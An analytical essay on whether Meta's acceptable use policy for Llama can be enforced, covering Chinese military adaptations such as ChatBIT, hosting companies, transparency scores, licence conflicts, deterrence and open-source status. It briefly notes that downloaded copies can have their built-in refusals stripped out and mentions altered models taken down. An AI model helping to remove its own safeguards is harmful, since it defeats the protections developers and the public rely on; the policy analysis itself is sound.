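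A policy can influence people even if its author never sues. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may obey terms of doubtful validity to avoid long and expensive litigation. That is a good reason to doubt that the policy is useless, at least for businesses with lawyers and money to lose. Kevin Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, likewise argues that such policies significantly affect the market, while conceding that they are hard to enforce.

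Better drafting might also help a little. Henderson and Lemley think that a small share of rules on responsible use could survive a challenge, especially specific ones that have little to do with copying. Meta's ban on using Llama to run critical infrastructure is more likely to survive than its broad reference to "military" uses. Meta could also set a sum payable for each breach, which would help with the problem of proving a loss, although courts won't enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty. The terms still wouldn't bind someone who had never agreed to the licence.

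Meta's right to sue hardly matters for many of the worst uses, because fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse material are crimes whatever the licence says. Prosecutors don't have to show that the offender accepted Meta's terms. Public authorities can also bring civil cases. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had allegedly used modified open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent, even though the models' developers had not sued.

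Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than leave the choice to AI companies. A law would apply to the hobbyist who never saw the licence, and voters could influence what it prohibited. But a law can't replace the whole policy unless legislators want the same bans as Meta. The Burlington electric company may not be breaking any law by letting Llama manage its grid, and if so, only Meta could sue it for using the model.

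## Can Meta detect violations, and does the policy change behaviour anyway?

Meta has to learn of a violation before it can terminate a licence or sue anyone. But it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model or look inside the tools that other companies build on it.

Meta therefore depends on other people to notice violations. Anyone can report one to an address Meta provides. Some users describe their work in academic papers, which journalists and analysts then read. Companies that host Llama may also spot misuse on their own systems. These channels mostly catch people who act in the open. They would probably miss a fraud gang that runs Llama on its own computer, because its victims see only emails that any language model could have written.

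### ChatBIT, the best-known case

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal, describes ChatBIT, a chatbot for analysing military intelligence from public sources. At least two of the paper's six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The team retrained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online, aiming to reduce the invented facts that made existing models unreliable for this work.

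They then compared ChatBIT's answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that another team had built from a Llama model of the same size. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable, but an answer can share many words with the right one and still get the key fact wrong. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, recounts a more telling example from the paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the question wrong.

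The paper reached a wide audience on 1 November 2024 through a Reuters story by Pomfret and Pang (2024), *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They reported that the researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

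Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorised and contrary to the policy. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether ChatBIT had achieved much. She called the 100,000 records used to train it "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT's developers started with a model already trained on about a trillion tokens and needed extra data only to specialise it.

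It is also doubtful that the policy applied to this model. Pomfret and Pang identified it as Llama 2 13B, as did RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. But Pomfret and Pang dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. Zhang and colleagues call their starting point "LLaMA-13B", which is how Meta wrote the first model's name. If they used the first model, the policy did not cover it, because Meta introduced the policy with Llama 2. Meta offered the first LLaMA for non-commercial research under separate terms, and the weights soon leaked, so the researchers may never have accepted any licence.

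Cheung describes two other projects that more clearly violate the policy, because both used Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, had the model choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. A team at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. Cheung also describes research on Llama for Chinese police work, such as summarising incident reports, but the policy has no general ban on police use.

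Cheung calls the licence's restrictions "paper tigers", which seems fair in the case of Chinese military researchers. They published under their own names and named the model they used, so they evidently did not fear Meta. A lawsuit against a foreign military institute would also have had little chance of stopping them.

The papers are a poor guide to how common violations are, because intelligence agencies, unlike researchers, usually don't want their work to be read. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that China's military and defence industry had built intelligence tools on generative AI models, including foreign ones. The papers also provide no evidence about American companies, which face a much greater legal risk from a Californian court.

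### Can hosting companies enforce the policy?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies run Llama on their own servers for customers. Unlike Meta, these hosts could in principle detect a violation and close the customer's account.

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found little evidence that hosts enforce developers' policies in this way. A host has its own policy and may offer dozens of models with different rules. Amazon, for example, distributed models from seven developers in 2024. Klyman identified 127 types of prohibited use across the industry, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 percent of those types. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would sometimes have to allow a prompt to one model and block the same prompt to another.

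Hugging Face mainly distributes files, so it usually has no prompts to check. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, Hugging Face can suspend or close accounts that break its content policy. It also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

Meta can use such sites to pressure people who publish altered versions of Llama. According to Techyon, a little-known website, a project called Heretic removed its Llama-based models from every repository it controlled after a firm acting for Meta sent it a legal notice. If this account is right, the notice was enough to get the models removed.

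Taking a model down from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that depict real people, its users organised to save the models. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Llama has been public for years, so many people already have copies, and anyone with a copy can strip out the model's built-in refusals.

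### What does Meta disclose about enforcement?

AI companies have rarely explained how they enforce their policies, even when they run their models themselves and can close users' accounts. In 2023 Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers for the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI companies disclose. All ten published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them, according to the shorter version of Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*.

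Meta still disclosed nothing about enforcement in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 items, five of them about acceptable use policies. The answers Meta submitted about Llama 4 appear with their scores in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta earned points for publishing which uses and users it prohibits. The entries on how it detects and handles violations, and on how often it acts, are both "Not disclosed" and scored zero.

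Meta could have earned both points by stating that it does not enforce the policy. It also scored zero on misuse reporting. It has an email address for reports, but to earn the point, it had to explain how quickly it responds and whether it publishes the results. Meta may be investigating reports privately or not reading them at all.

The blanks on enforcement are more informative than Meta's total score. The total fell by 29 points from the 2024 edition, partly because Wan and colleagues had made the test harder by replacing more than half of the items.

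A long list of prohibitions does not indicate strict enforcement. Klyman reviewed 30 developers' policies line by line and found that Meta's prohibited 44 types of use, tied with Stability AI's for the most among developers of open-weight models. Open-weight developers prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers that keep their weights private. Klyman suggests that a long list may be less of a burden to a developer that cannot enforce the rules against individual users.

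### Do the terms reach the people who use the model?

People can follow the policy only if they know about it, and many use Llama through software that someone else wrote. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced what happens to a model's licence when the model is built into other software. The study searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, checked that the programs actually ran the models, and compared each model's licence with the program's.

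Some of the models had licences written specifically for machine learning, which often restrict use, but only 0.4 percent of the programs built on those models kept a licence of that kind. Across all types of licence, the model's licence conflicted with the program's in 35.5 percent of the links between the two, usually because the programmer had chosen a permissive licence with no use restrictions.

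These figures may overstate the number of breaches. A program can download Llama from Hugging Face when it runs instead of including the model, in which case the user must still accept Meta's terms to get the weights. The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's rules for comparing licences, which were not designed for AI models, the rate was only 3.2 percent. Still, someone who finds a program with a permissive licence has little reason to suspect that the model it uses comes with a ban on military use.

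Llama's licence resembles the Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which allow free reuse but restrict how the model is used. McDuff and colleagues group the two together. They looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs and similar licences accounted for 12.1 percent of the licensed models, and standard open-source licences for 61.5 percent.

McDuff and colleagues want better tools for checking whether people obey such licences. Existing software can detect that a program uses a particular model, but it is much worse at detecting what the program is for. They suggest three additions:

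- fingerprints that identify the model behind a service
- watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output that reveal where it came from
- a public forum where people can report violations

A watermark might link a batch of fake reviews to Llama, but it wouldn't help Meta detect a radar-jamming system whose output never leaves a military network. McDuff and colleagues expect that without tools such as watermarks, some developers may try to make their models bad at prohibited tasks.

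### Does the policy deter anyone?

The best defence of the policy is that it can work without detection. Companies have legal reasons to comply, and Klyman points out that most people don't want to do the prohibited things anyway. Lawyers at the electric company in Burlington, for instance, could find the grid example in Meta's FAQ and tell the engineers to choose another model, even though Meta would probably never have found out.

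There is some indirect evidence that companies pay attention to use restrictions. Klyman suggests that certain developers leave them out because cautious lawyers might steer business customers towards a model without them. That concern would be unfounded if companies ignored the restrictions.

The policy may also affect people who never read it. Klyman notes that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid risks such as terrorism, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice, which correspond to prohibitions in the policy. The model may therefore refuse when a user asks for help with one of these. But Meta could have trained the model the same way without a policy.

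Some researchers hope policies will also create shared norms. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept that developers often have no practical way to monitor or stop misuse. They argue that a policy can still set expectations, which others can help uphold. A download site could make users acknowledge the rules before downloading a model, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

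Acceptable use policies are not yet widespread. In January 2026 Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 106 had one. Meta dropped its use restrictions for Muse Glimmer later that year.

Nobody appears to have measured whether these policies reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and propose comparing misuse rates across models with stronger and weaker rules. Such a study would be difficult because researchers can't see private use any better than Meta can. It would also have to account for the fact that people with bad intentions may choose unrestricted models.

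For now, the case that the policy deters violations is based on what we know about companies and their lawyers. That is a good reason to expect compliance from a bank or a utility, but not from a teenager with a gaming computer. Klyman also doubts that such policies change how the average individual behaves.

### Does the policy burden the wrong people?

If careful companies obey the policy and criminals ignore it, the policy may mostly prevent harmless or useful work. For example, the Burlington company might have used Llama to predict demand and avoid power cuts. A fraudster already willing to risk prison is unlikely to be deterred by a software licence.

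The policy may also hinder safety researchers. Klyman cites a study which found that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its usage policy, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection. Llama researchers are better off in one way, because Meta can't cut off a model that runs on their own computers. But the Llama 3.2 and 4 policies ban removing safety measures and make no exception for testing how easily they can be removed. Meta did not disclose to Stanford CRFM whether it would take legal action against researchers acting in good faith.

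Klyman also objects that these policies shift responsibility from the developer to users, who may be badly placed to bear it. The ban on self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it online, but much less for a person in distress who asks a chatbot for help and would be at fault under the policy.

The objection is strongest for prohibitions aimed at deliberate wrongdoing, where the policy adds little to the deterrent effect of criminal law and its broad wording can worry people with legitimate projects. The objection is weaker where the danger comes from carelessness. A utility that lets an unreliable model control its grid could unintentionally cause a blackout, and utilities tend to read licences. The policy therefore restrains the people who might cause the damage, although it also blocks projects that would have been safe. Meta has offered to consider individual requests,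 which could allow some of those projects to go ahead if it responds.

### Does the policy mean that Llama is not open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to the policy because that definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that bans military or nuclear work therefore does not qualify as open source, even if the ban is sensible. McDuff and colleagues trace this idea to the four freedoms of free software, the first of which is the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

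The rule is this strict for practical reasons. Programmers combine components from hundreds of sources, and they rely on the open-source label to know they can do so without checking which uses each author prohibits. If every author banned a few uses, a company would have to check its product against every list, and check again whenever the product changed. Klyman identified 127 types of prohibited use, which suggests that these checks could take a long time.

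Calling a model open source can also have legal consequences. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act generally exempts models under a "free and open-source license" from a duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that calls a restricted model open source may therefore be claiming a legal exemption as well as credit for generosity.

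Defenders of use restrictions can accept all this and still want them. Chae and colleagues propose adding an acceptable use policy to a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models, because they think standard open-source licences leave no room for safety rules. Their licence would fail the Open Source Initiative's test for the same reason as Llama's. The Initiative's objection shows that Meta is wrong to call Llama open source, but it doesn't settle whether the bans do any good.

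Meta's executives have promoted Llama as open source, but the company is more careful in its FAQ. When answering whether the models are open source, Meta says they come under a "bespoke commercial license". It could call them open-weight without changing the policy.
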